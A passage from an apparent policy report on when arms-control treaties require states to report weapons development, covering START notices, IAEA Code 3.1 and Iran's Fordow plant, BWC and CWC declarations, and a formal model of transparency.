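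Prototypes still had identification numbers, and their owner had to report their movements. This was much more information than the single yearly total of research tanks reported under the CFE Treaty. Prototypes also could not stay at submarine bases or at the maintenance facilities of ICBM bases, which would have made it harder to turn a stock of them into a usable force without anyone noticing.

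Still, the formal declaration of a new type could come late. Both treaties required it after the twentieth flight test or at least 30 days before deployment, whichever came first. Twenty tests is a lot for a modern missile. Russia began deploying its RS-24, a mobile ICBM with several warheads, after only a handful. The 30-day rule would apply to a missile like that, giving other states about as much warning as they might get of a new tank under the Vienna Document. The useful early warning came from the notices about prototypes and tests.

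The duty to report also depended on what counted as a new missile. Under New START, a missile was a new type if it differed from every declared type in the number of stages, the kind of propellant, or, by more than 3 per cent, the length or first-stage diameter. If an existing missile's first stage was 2 metres wide, a new design had to differ by more than 6 centimetres to qualify on diameter alone. The parties chose 3 per cent because it matched the tolerance of their measurements during inspections. Better guidance or a different warhead would not make a missile a new type, although either might matter more to the other country.

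### Notices of launches and data from tests

The duty to announce missile tests is older than the START treaties. In the Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement of May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every ICBM and SLBM launch. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads are expected to land. The rule applies to both prototype tests and routine firings of thirty-year-old missiles, and the sender does not have to explain the launch's purpose.

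The agreement exists mainly to prevent a false alarm. A radar crew that sees a missile rising has only minutes to decide whether it is an attack, and advance notice gives the crew an innocent explanation. The START I rules reflect this priority. A state could suspend most of its notices during an emergency dispersal of its forces, but according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*, it still had to announce launches under the 1988 agreement. Launch notices are most valuable in a crisis because governments are likely to withhold other information then.

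Launch notices help only if they reach the right people. In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told neighbouring countries weeks earlier, but the message never reached the Russian early-warning crews, who reported a possible missile attack. President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the rocket fell harmlessly near Spitsbergen.

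About 145 states have subscribed to the Hague Code of Conduct, which countries began to join in November 2002. They promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets in advance, giving the general class of vehicle, the launch area, the planned direction and the launch window. Each year they also describe their missile policies and report the number and class of ballistic missiles they launched in the year before. The Code is a political commitment without inspections, and China, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan have not joined. It covers only ballistic missiles and space rockets, so the Code doesn't require states to report test flights of cruise missiles.

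A launch notice announces a test but reveals very little about the missile. To learn more, other states need telemetry. START I generally required each side to hand over recordings from its flight tests and restricted encryption, which suited a treaty that limited throw-weight and numbers of warheads. New START reduced the exchange to the same number of launches on each side, up to five a year. Each side could encrypt the signals from any launch whose data it did not plan to share.

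The timetable was also slow. The parties met in the first 65 days of each year to discuss the exchange for the previous year's launches, then had another 60 days to deliver the recordings. Data from a test in early January 2012 might therefore have arrived in May 2013, about 16 months later. Telemetry from the re-entry vehicle, which carries the warhead down through the atmosphere, was exempt.

### Avangard and the weapons outside the categories

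That exemption mattered for Avangard, a Russian hypersonic glide vehicle. A missile carries it to the edge of space, where it separates and glides towards its target, manoeuvring on the way. Russia had been testing such vehicles for more than a decade before President Putin announced Avangard by name on 1 March 2018. Under New START, Russia had to announce launches of the missiles that carried it, but didn't have to reveal what a missile was carrying and could encrypt everything the glider transmitted.

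American inspectors saw Avangard on 24–26 November 2019, nearly 21 months after its public announcement and only a month before it entered service. Russia had planned to put it into service in December, and on 27 December the defence ministry announced that the first regiment had gone on duty. The ministry presented the visit as a contribution to keeping the treaty effective. An exhibition was probably due anyway, because the treaty required exhibitions of new variants and Russia had put the glider on an existing type of ICBM, the UR-100N.

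Unlike the speech, the visit let inspectors look at the real object and learn to recognise it, so that they could later count it during inspections. But American intelligence had known for years that Russia was developing a glide vehicle, and the news had been on Russian television nearly two years before the visit.

In the same speech Putin presented Burevestnik, a cruise missile with a nuclear engine that in theory gives it almost unlimited range, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that can carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Neither fits the treaty's categories of ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber, so none of the events in Article III applied to them. Russian officials accepted that Avangard fell under the treaty but maintained that these two did not.

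Under New START, a side that believed a "new kind" of strategic offensive arm was emerging could raise the matter in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's standing committee. The other side then had to discuss it, but didn't have to delay deployment during the discussions. The state building the weapon had no duty to raise the matter first, so the procedure depended on its rival finding out about the weapon by other means.

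START I had been stricter. A state had to report a new kind of strategic arm no later than 30 days after its first flight test, with a description and the date, unless the parties had already taken up the matter in their committee. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*, however, tests that only proved a concept did not count, and the duty began with the first test as a vehicle for delivering a weapon. A government could therefore have described several early flights of a nuclear engine as experiments without reporting them. It's also unclear what a "flight test" would have meant for Poseidon, which travels underwater.

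The United States also had reason to accept a weaker rule in 2010 because, like Russia, it wanted to keep its next weapon out of the treaty. It was considering long-range missiles with conventional warheads, and it told Russia during the negotiations that non-nuclear systems outside the existing definitions would not count as new kinds. The U.S. Senate's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) includes a letter from Obama assuring senators that the treaty placed no constraints on developing or testing these planned weapons.

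### What has applied since February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, but much of the reporting had ended earlier. The two sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States responded in June by stopping most of its own notices. Both said they would continue to announce missile launches under the 1988 agreement. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the main numerical limits for another year, but his offer did not include notices or inspections. The United States had not formally accepted it when the treaty expired.

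When the treaty lapsed, so did its duties to exhibit new types and to report a missile leaving its factory, a closed silo door, a launched submarine or a new bomber airframe. The 1988 agreement remains because it is a separate instrument. The 1989 agreement on major strategic exercises and the Hague Code also continue. In practice, a launch is the only kind of event in a missile's development that the United States and Russia must still report to each other.

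There was an earlier gap between START I, which expired in December 2009, and New START, which entered into force 14 months later. Russia deployed the RS-24 missile in between without having to exhibit it, so the negotiators had to add a provision requiring Russia to do so once New START was in force. If the two countries ever negotiate a successor, they will probably need such provisions for more weapons.

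### Where research ends and development begins

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 mainly set limits and bans, but its parties had to decide when development begins, a question that any early reporting rule also raises. Article V prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Neither side intended to forbid research, so they needed to distinguish it from development.

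Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban began when a component moved from the laboratory to field testing, either as a prototype or as a "breadboard" model, a rough working assembly of the parts. He explained that satellites and other national technical means could not observe work inside a laboratory, so neither side could have checked a ban on it. The Russian text also used a verb closer to "create", which fits an object better than an idea.

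The limits on development and testing in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty were clear enough while neither party much wanted to exceed them. In the 1980s the Reagan administration began the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop missile defences that included weapons in space. In 1985 the administration adopted a broader reading of the treaty, under which the ban on development and testing did not apply to technologies that were new since 1972, such as lasers. Several of the original negotiators and many senators rejected this reading, and the Clinton administration returned to the older one in 1993. Meanwhile, the Pentagon justified some of its field experiments by arguing that the devices were not capable enough to count as components of a missile defence. Other states could observe a device being moved outdoors, but whether it counted as a component was a matter of judgement,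 and the state doing the test had a strong incentive to decide that it did not.

### Are these the first events a satellite can see?

Smith's explanation suggests a general rule that negotiators start the duty to report at the first event other states can observe from space. The rule has some support, but it fits some of the triggers much better than others. When a bomber leaves its assembly building or a submarine enters the water, a large object moves from under a roof into the open. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications* also describes the START I notices as a way to help the other side understand activities that its sensors detect.

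| Weapon or event | START I | New START | What a satellite might see earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM silo | Report within five days of the start of digging | Counts when the door first closes | Under New START, the entire excavation |
| Factory-built missile | Counts when it leaves the factory | The same, with 48 hours' notice if it uses solid fuel | Deliveries to the factory |
| Launch tube on a submarine | Counts when the submarine enters the water | The same | Sections of hull moving around the yard |
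| Heavy bomber | Counts when the airframe leaves its assembly building | The same | New hangars and runways |
| Missile of a new type | Declaration within five days of the twentieth flight test, or 30 days before deployment | Declaration after the twentieth flight test, or 30 days before deployment | Up to 20 flight tests |
| New kind of strategic arm | Report within 30 days of its first flight test as a weapon | No fixed event | Test sites and experimental flights |

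Silos are the clearest case where visibility doesn't explain when a report is due. Satellites can detect a silo almost as soon as digging starts. In 2021 Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute used commercial images to find more than a hundred silos under construction in the desert near Yumen in China, which is not a party to any of these treaties. START I required a report during construction, and a silo counted towards its limits once workers had finished digging and pouring the concrete, or after 12 months if that was sooner. New START moved this point to the closing of the door, by which time a satellite could have watched the site for many months. The later date makes sense for a different reason, which is that a silo without a door can't launch a missile.

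Other triggers came before anything a satellite could reliably see. The 48-hour notice was necessary because a missile leaving a factory is easy to miss. START I also required a report when a submarine left a covered hall after conversion to a different missile because, according to the American analysis, satellites might not detect the exit. These reports made the events observable by telling the other side where and when to look.

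The naval treaties fit the rule worst because they preceded satellites by decades and required reports from the time a government authorised a ship or set its yearly building programme. They are relevant to AI because governments agreed to report decisions that nobody else could see, and a training run also produces nothing that can be seen leaving a building. Governments then lied more readily about a ship's tonnage, which nobody else could measure, than about its existence.

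It would be more accurate to say that negotiators looked for an event that had a definite date, came before the weapon was ready to use, and could be checked by the other side with some help from the owner. Within those limits, they bargained over how much freedom to leave the engineers. When no single event satisfied both sides, they sometimes offered a choice. A nuclear cruise missile for a bomber is small enough to leave a factory in an ordinary lorry, and START I let its owner report a new type either within five days of the first one leaving the factory or at least six months before the first one reached a bomber base.

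## Which agreements require reports on the research itself?

States report on research mainly under agreements about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The naval treaties and START I required reports as early as a decision to build or a first prototype, but they did not require governments to describe their scientists' research. The agreements that do require this are all based on bans. Non-nuclear states that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 promise not to develop, produce or keep biological and chemical weapons, respectively.

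All three treaties allow peaceful or protective work that uses much of the same knowledge as weapons work. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a laboratory that tests gas masks needs some poison gas. Most of the reports cover this permitted work.

### The two versions of Code 3.1

Each non-nuclear party to the NPT concludes a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The agreement is vague about when a state must report. Iran's, for example, requires it to submit a new facility's design "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters the facility. Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements, a more technical document, sets the specific deadline.

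The entry has two versions. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and Relevant Provisions of Security Council* (2007), a report on Iran, quotes the 1976 version, which required design information "normally not later than 180 days" before the date the facility "is scheduled to receive nuclear material for the first time". The IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (2017), a model text, contains the modified version, which requires preliminary design information "as soon as the decision to construct or to authorize construction has been taken", whichever decision comes first.

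The modified version also adds several later deadlines, and the 180-day rule survives as the last of them.

| Stage of the project | Due under the 1976 version | Due under the modified version |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | Nothing | Preliminary design information, at once |
| Design work | Nothing | Further information as the design develops |
| 180 days before construction starts | Nothing | A completed questionnaire based on the construction plans |
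| 180 days before nuclear material arrives | Design information | A completed questionnaire based on the plant as built |

Suppose a government decides in January 2027 to build an enrichment plant that will receive its first uranium in January 2034. The IAEA would hear about the plant in January 2027 under the modified version, but possibly not until July 2033 under the 1976 version.

The IAEA's governing board made the change in 1992, the year after inspectors uncovered a large secret enrichment programme in Iraq. One practical reason, according to Acton (2009) in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*, was that 180 days left the agency too little time to plan its safeguards. Inspectors have to decide where to put cameras, seals and measuring equipment, which is much easier before builders pour the concrete.

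Because the modified version sets an earlier date, building an enrichment plant in secret is itself a violation, and nobody has to prove what the plant is for. Under the 1976 version, a state could keep the construction secret for years without breaking the rule, so foreign intelligence agencies that found the plant could only express concern.

The rule can apply to military projects too. Rauf (2026) argues that South Korea must report its early plans for nuclear-powered attack submarines under the modified code, although the submarines would carry conventional weapons. The duty has begun only if South Korea has decided to build them, rather than just to pursue them, and governments can announce a project long before they admit to having made that decision.

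### Natanz, Fordow and Iran's return to the older version

Iran built two enrichment plants in secret, one under each version of the rule. An Iranian opposition group revealed the first, at Natanz, in August 2002. Iran still followed the 1976 version, so its failure to report the construction was not in itself a breach. It agreed to the modified version in February 2003 through an exchange of letters.

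Iran reversed this four years later. On 24 March 2007 the UN Security Council tightened sanctions on Iran in resolution 1747. According to Iran Watch's *Elham* (2007), a government spokesman called the resolution illegal the next day and announced that Iran would halt part of its cooperation with the IAEA until its case returned there from the Council. He also cited a law of December 2006 that required the government to review that cooperation. On 29 March Iran wrote to the IAEA that it was suspending the modified code and would "revert" to the 1976 version.

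Iran argued that its parliament had never ratified the modified code. The IAEA replied that neither side could change agreed Subsidiary Arrangements alone, and that the safeguards agreement contained no procedure for suspending them. Acton adds that Iran had not asked its parliament to ratify the original arrangements either, and that as the plant at Natanz grew, Iran accepted other changes to them without a vote.

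The IAEA has the stronger argument. Its model text provides for amendment by an exchange of notes, which is roughly what happened in 2003, and Iran had applied the modified code for four years before it cited the lack of ratification.

Iran's breach was narrower than some of its critics suggested. In the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), the agency's lawyer found that Iran was violating the Subsidiary Arrangements but considered it difficult to call this a breach of the safeguards agreement itself. The agency had accepted the 180-day rule as a valid reading of the agreement for some 22 years, and dozens of other states were not yet bound by anything like the modified code. He judged Iran's refusal to let inspectors visit a reactor under construction at Arak more severely, finding it inconsistent with the safeguards agreement, although late reporting also left the agency without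 information about an unfinished plant.

Iran disclosed the second plant, Fordow, in a letter of 21 September 2009. Four days later the American, French and British leaders, who had evidently known about it for some time, denounced it in public. Inspectors visited the plant, near the city of Qom, in late October. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009) reports that they found it in an advanced stage of construction, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The pipes and mounting pads were in place, but there were no centrifuges or nuclear material.

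Whether the letter was late depends on which version of the code applied. Iran said it had decided in the second half of 2007 to build the plant and expected to start operating it in 2011. If the first uranium was due on 1 January 2011, the 1976 version would have required a report by about 5 July 2010, so the letter was more than nine months early. Under the modified version, it was about two years late, even by Iran's own dates.

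The dates were also in dispute. The IAEA had commercial satellite images showing construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Several governments told the agency that design work on the plant had begun in 2006, before Iran gave up the modified code. Iran replied that the site was one of several shelters it had prepared against air attack, and that its atomic energy organisation had received the site only in 2007.

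The inspectors could not determine this from the images, because a tunnel for an enrichment plant looks much like any other tunnel. They asked to see the original engineering drawings and to interview the designers. The main weakness of a reporting duty that starts with a decision is that most of the evidence for the decision's date is in the files of the state under suspicion.

The modified code did not reveal Fordow either. Foreign intelligence agencies did, and Iran probably sent its letter because it had learned that they knew. But the code allowed the IAEA to record a violation at once. The IAEA stated that the late declaration reduced its confidence that there were no other hidden plants, then asked Iran to confirm that it had not decided to build any.

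The same standard applied to a power station at Darkhovin that Iranian officials had publicly announced. Iran did not send the IAEA its preliminary design until 22 September 2009, and the agency treated this as a violation too, although construction was not due to start until 2011. Applying the rule even to announced projects means that inspectors can ask for a design without first judging whether the project is suspicious. This may look pedantic in Darkhovin's case, since a power station the public knows about is an unlikely place to hide a bomb programme.

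Security Council Resolution 1929 removed most of the legal doubt in June 2010. It required Iran to comply fully with its safeguards agreement, including by applying the modified code, according to a UN Security Council (2011) document. Iran promised to apply the code again under the 2015 nuclear deal but stopped in February 2021, after the United States had left the deal. The IAEA again replied that Iran could not suspend the code on its own.

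### Research and ten-year plans

Reporting under Code 3.1 begins when a state decides to build a nuclear facility. A separate, voluntary agreement, the Additional Protocol, covers much of the research done before that decision, and more than 140 states now have one in force. Under the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), a state declares research and development related to the nuclear fuel cycle (the processes from uranium to spent fuel) even when the work involves no nuclear material.

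Such work is included because engineers can nearly finish developing some processes without any uranium. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) gives the example of centrifuges. A team can design the rotor, build it and spin it empty at full speed. If the duty to report applied only to work with nuclear material, the IAEA might not learn of the machine until it was ready for use.

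A state must declare any fuel-cycle research that it funds, authorises, controls or commissions, including work abroad. For private research, it need only make "every reasonable effort" to inform the agency, and only about enrichment, the reprocessing of spent fuel and the treatment of certain radioactive wastes, which are the areas closest to producing bomb material. The first declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, and updates are due by 15 May each year.

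The protocol exempts "theoretical or basic scientific research". Under the guidelines, a state can find the boundary by asking whether the research would have a direct application if it succeeded, and whether that application would help to develop one of the listed nuclear processes. A state should therefore report a chemist's project to measure reaction rates for use in a reprocessing plant, but similar chemistry to recover an isotope for hospitals would not meet the second test. Feasibility studies and computer simulations also count, so a state may have to declare a project that exists only as software.

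This test depends on the purpose of the work, whereas the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty's boundary depended on whether a device had left the laboratory. Purpose is harder for an outsider to check, but the test covers work that never leaves the laboratory, so a state can't avoid it by keeping a prototype there.

A declaration doesn't have to reveal much. The guidelines call for a title, an address, a short description, the aims and the progress so far. In their example, a laboratory in the imaginary country of Ruritania is studying whether a laser method for separating stable isotopes could also enrich uranium. The entry takes a few lines and gives the study's stage (feasibility), funding (private) and expected end date (2003), but no technical results. If Ruritania cancels a project, it reports the project one last time.

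States must also declare their general plans for the next ten years, once the responsible authorities have approved them. Ruritania's plans include a laboratory-scale test of the laser method from 2003 to 2006, if the studies go well. The guidelines state that such a plan does not replace early design information. When Ruritania decides to build an enrichment plant, the project leaves the ten-year plan and comes under Code 3.1. The IAEA could therefore follow the project from feasibility study to finished plant, because Ruritania must report it at every stage.

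The protocol limits how the IAEA can check these declarations. The agency may not "mechanistically or systematically" verify what states report. It can ask to visit a declared research location outside a nuclear site only to resolve a question or an inconsistency. It must first give the state a chance to explain, and it normally gives at least 24 hours' notice. The state can arrange the visit to protect commercial secrets, and if it can't provide access, it must try to satisfy the agency another way.

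The declarations are useful mainly because inspectors can compare them with other evidence. If a country reports no research on centrifuges but imports the special steel used in their rotors, inspectors have reason to ask about the imports.

Iran's case gives some idea of how useful this information is. Iran applied the protocol for a while without ratifying it, then stopped in early 2006. A little over a year later, the IAEA wrote that it no longer received information on centrifuge research or the manufacture of components, and that its knowledge of parts of the programme had deteriorated. In 2009 it could confirm that there was no reprocessing research at two facilities, but it could not confirm this for the rest of the country. Throughout this period, Iran still let inspectors count the uranium at its declared plants.

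### The yearly forms on biodefence

The BWC relies on its parties to exchange information every year, as it has no inspectors and no equivalent of the IAEA. The parties agreed to the exchange in 1986 and sent the first reports, called confidence-building measures, in 1987. The promise to file them is political, so a state that files nothing does not violate the treaty.

The forms are due by 15 April and cover the previous calendar year. States use them to report on high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease, relevant laws, vaccine factories and any offensive or defensive programmes since 1946. One form covers current biodefence research, meaning work to detect, prevent and treat the effects of a biological attack. A state says whether it has such a programme and, if so, describes its aims, funding and use of contractors. It then fills in a sheet for each facility that devotes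 a substantial part of its resources to the programme. The sheet lists the facility's location, laboratory space at each containment level, number of staff, types of microbes and toxins studied, and recent publications.

A complete set of forms would be more detailed than most of what states report about research on tanks or missiles. It would show where a country does its biodefence work, roughly how many people do it and which diseases they study.

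Few sets are complete, however. Roughly half of the convention's nearly 190 parties have filed in a typical recent year, up from about four in ten around 2010. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that China has filed every year since 1989 and that its reports include biodefence research. According to UNODA's *CBM Report Submissions* (2026), the public can read a report only if the state that filed it agrees. Some of the states that don't file probably have no biodefence programme and few officials to fill in forms, but it is hard to tell a state with nothing to report from one that prefers not to report.

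Nobody verifies the forms that do arrive. In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues list doubts about the forms' completeness and accuracy among the reasons for their limited value, along with low participation, restricted access and a shortage of analysis. An unverified declaration can still be useful if someone compares it with scientific papers, budgets and earlier declarations, but this takes staff and language skills that most foreign ministries don't have.

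The Soviet Union's reports showed that a form nobody checks can mislead. The country took part from the first exchange in 1987 while running the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Its reports presented military laboratories as defensive. In 1992 Russia used the form on past programmes to admit that offensive work had continued until that year, though Western governments thought the admission incomplete. By then they had learned far more from defectors than from the forms.

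Reform has been slow. The parties last changed the forms in 2011, and then only slightly, according to a United Nations transcript of a meeting in August 2025. In 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Its mandate, which UNIDIR (2026) reproduces, includes confidence-building and verification, and requires any new measures to avoid harming scientific research.

### Laboratories under the Chemical Weapons Convention

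The CWC has the most explicit duty to declare weapons research, but it mainly covers past work. Within 30 days of joining, a state must declare any facility designed, built or used since 1 January 1946 primarily for developing chemical weapons. This includes laboratories and test sites, and the state must give the location, nature and general scope of the work at each. States could disagree about what "primarily" means. A university laboratory that spent a tenth of its time on nerve agents would probably fall outside the rule, even if it made the important discoveries.

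Current research on protection has separate rules. States send yearly information on their protective programmes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's inspectorate. They also declare the few facilities that make the most dangerous chemicals for these programmes. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of these chemicals a year for medical or other non-protective research doesn't have to declare that production.

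Syria is the hardest case so far. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a nerve agent attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the OPCW gave it a week to list its chemical weapons sites, including those for research and development. Its early declarations left out laboratories that it later acknowledged after an OPCW team questioned it repeatedly. Much of the dispute concerned the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, a state body that also did ordinary military and civilian research.

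In 2016 the OPCW's executive council ordered twice-yearly inspections of two of the centre's sites, Barzah and Jamrayah. Inspectors saw nothing there in 2017 that was inconsistent with Syria's obligations. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France destroyed buildings at Barzah with missiles, saying the site was a centre of the chemical weapons programme. That November inspectors took a sample at Barzah containing a controlled chemical that can be connected with nerve agents, and the OPCW found Syria's explanation insufficient. Neither the 2017 inspections nor the 2018 sample could establish what the centre's staff had been doing in 2012.

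### Does a prohibition make openness cheaper?

These duties may all exist because a prohibition makes openness less risky for an honest state. Reporting research on a new missile that a country may lawfully build reveals a real military secret, but a country that obeys a ban has no such secret to reveal, so only a country violating the ban has much to lose by reporting.

The nuclear rules give this some support. Britain may lawfully have nuclear weapons, and its version of the Additional Protocol covers fuel-cycle research only if the work is done for or with a non-nuclear state, or is otherwise relevant to one. A non-nuclear state must declare its own research as well. But this difference could equally reflect the purpose of the inspections, which is to check whether states are secretly trying to get nuclear weapons. There is little point in checking this in Britain, because it already has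 them.

The CWC's duty to report old development sites fits the explanation best, because a state that has really given up its weapons has no further military use for the programme's secrets, though they may still embarrass it.

Biodefence research is hard to report openly because a full account can reveal a country's weaknesses. An honest state may study which microbes could defeat its vaccines, how far they would drift on the wind and which attacks its sensors would miss, all of which is legal. In September 2001, *The New York Times* reported that the United States had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomblet, assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts and planned to make a strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines. American officials called all three projects defensive, but the United States had not described them in its yearly BWC declarations. Two months earlier,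 it had rejected a draft agreement on verifying the BWC, partly because it thought inspections would endanger national security and commercial secrets.

Talks on verification have not recovered much since. CBW Events (2025) reports that the convention's annual meetings in 2023 and 2024 held no substantive discussions. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the working group was due to meet for the ninth time in August 2026, with confidence-building and transparency still among its topics.

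A prohibition therefore makes it easy for states to disclose their research only when the research it permits is not sensitive. States have agreed to report on sensitive research, such as biodefence, but have kept the reports general, voluntary in practice and free of inspection.

Whether an agreement requires reports on research probably also depends on how much warning states would get without them. An enrichment plant can switch from reactor fuel to bomb material with the same machines, perhaps within months, so a report made only once production starts could arrive too late to help. The ABM Treaty required no declarations of research, perhaps because field tests would have given years of warning before anyone could deploy a working defence in space. But its parties also had legal research on missile defence that they wanted to keep secret, so we can't tell from the treaty which reason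 mattered more.

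## What do states gain and lose by reporting late?

Major American weapon programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). The office expects the average to rise because some programmes have postponed earlier milestones without moving their delivery dates. If a weapon took 12 years and entered service in June, the Vienna Document would require its owner to report the plan the previous December, about 96 per cent of the way through those 12 years.

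European programmes can take longer. For three well-known European weapons, the Vienna Document's one-year deadline for demonstrating them came 14 to 17 years after the development contract.

| Weapon | Development contract | First flight or prototype | First deliveries to the forces | Deadline for a demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurofighter Typhoon | 1988 | 1994 | 2003 | 2004 |
| Tiger attack helicopter | 1989 | 1991 | 2005 | 2006 |
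| Puma infantry fighting vehicle | 2002 | 2005 | 2015 | 2016 |

The last column gives the latest date the rule would have allowed, but a government could have invited its neighbours sooner. Foreign officers had little need to wait for an invitation to see the Typhoon, because it was flying at air shows in the 1990s and its makers wanted export customers. The delay matters much more when the weapon comes from a country that hides its prototypes and publishes little about its budget.

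### Reasons to wait

An early report can help a rival. If a government describes a new radar six years before the first one is ready, its rival has six years to design aircraft that are harder for that radar to detect. An early report can also expose weakness. A country that truthfully reports no work on air defence tells its neighbours to expect little new ground-based air defence for about a decade.

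Many projects also fail. Since 1990 the Pentagon's most expensive programmes have wasted billions of dollars, often without delivering anything usable, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). The US Army began work on the Comanche, a stealthy scout helicopter, in the early 1980s and at one point planned to buy more than 1,200. It cancelled the programme in 2004, after spending about $7 billion and flying two prototypes. If the United States had accurately reported the plan in 1990, a rival might have spent heavily on defences against a fleet that was never built.

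Faster programmes have the same problem. The Pentagon's route for rapid prototyping and fielding is meant to take five years, but GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that joined it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies. Some programmes are ending without a weapon that troops could use. A project's start date is therefore a poor guide to whether or when it will produce a weapon.

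Early work is also hard to inspect. The CFE Treaty had an unusually thorough inspection system for its time, but *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (Koulik and Kokoski, 1991) points out that it did not include continuous monitoring at any factory or storage site. To check a list of prototypes, inspectors would have needed that kind of access to company workshops as well, and without it the parties would have had to rely on each other's declarations.

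For a government that mainly fears a surprise attack, fielded forces matter most, because a weapon that exists only as a design can't be used. But a state can fire a prototype. On 21 November 2024 Russia struck the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a new medium-range missile called Oreshnik. American officials described the missile as experimental, and President Putin called the strike a test in combat conditions. Russia gave the United States brief notice of the launch, but a report on entry into service would not have been due yet.

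### The price of being watched

These arguments give reasons to think that openness has disadvantages for states, but not how large the disadvantages must be before states refuse it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) offer a formal answer in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They ask why two rivals rarely negotiate the settlement that an arms race would produce, when they could in principle do so and save the expense of arming. They find it incomplete to say, as is usual, that each fears the other will cheat, because a state could dispel that fear by letting in enough inspectors.

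Their model has two states, A and B, in a dispute that continues over many periods. In each period A either takes a costly action, which could be war, sanctions or an arms build-up, or offers B a share of whatever they are disputing. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. It can then secretly invest in arms, at some cost and with a certain chance of success. If the investment succeeds, everyone can see that B is stronger, and A has to make better offers from then on. Until it succeeds, A has some chance of detecting the attempt.

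Without a deal, B invests, and A either tolerates this or takes its costly action. Under a deal, B promises not to arm and A gives it a larger share in return. B will keep its promise only if the reward it might lose outweighs what it could gain by cheating. In symbols, a deal needs

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here δ is the weight the states give to the next period compared with this one, λ is the chance that an investment succeeds, τ is A's chance of detecting an investment that hasn't yet succeeded, and k is the cost of investing. S is the value a deal saves by avoiding conflict. W is what B could expect from a conflict once B is armed, and V is what B would get if A caught and punished it.

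As an invented example, suppose the dispute is worth 1 in each period and the states value the next period at 90 per cent of the current one, so that all periods together are worth 10. A conflict would leave A with 5 and B with 4, so a deal would save 1. Once armed, B could expect 8 from a conflict. Arming costs 0.1 per period and succeeds one time in five. The right side of the formula is then 0.9 × 0.2 × (8 − 4) − 0.1, or 0.62, and A needs at least a 61 per cent chance of detecting B's investment. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

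Suppose A's satellites and spies give it only a 40 per cent chance of detecting forbidden weapons. Inspectors could raise this to 70 per cent, which would be enough. But they would also see B's air defences, which would help A in a war. If this raised A's expected result from a war from 5 to 5.2 and lowered B's, a deal would still be possible. If it raised A's result to 5.5, no division of the 10 would give both states enough to stay in the deal, and B would keep the inspectors out. The limit is about 5.3. Coe and Vaynman call this second condition the security requirement.

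In the model, when monitoring reveals nothing else of military use, some deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because B can allow more monitoring until A is satisfied. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both states arm and find that their main results still hold.

The model concerns limits on weapons, but it may also help explain why reporting dates vary so much. The Vienna Document's rules on new weapons set no limit that a state could secretly exceed, so the parties don't need a minimum level of transparency. Only the security requirement applies, so they can settle for a late and rather general report. A limit on numbers does need a minimum, which helps explain why the START treaties required more transparency. A ban needs a higher minimum still. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of zero nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because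 cheating would change the balance of power more.

How easily inspectors can monitor a stage of weapons work depends on how conspicuous the work is and what else they would see while checking it, so none of this favours late reporting as such. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, with a ban on making it into weapons. Production comes earlier, but it happens slowly in a few large plants. A state could make the weapons quickly at any of many military bases and disguise the work as ordinary explosives testing. The earlier stage is therefore easier to watch without learning a country's other secrets.

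### Iraq, Britain and the empty cupboard

Iraq, one of Coe and Vaynman's historical cases, had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The sites it most wanted to protect included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of a security service that both hid weapons programmes and guarded him. American intelligence had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

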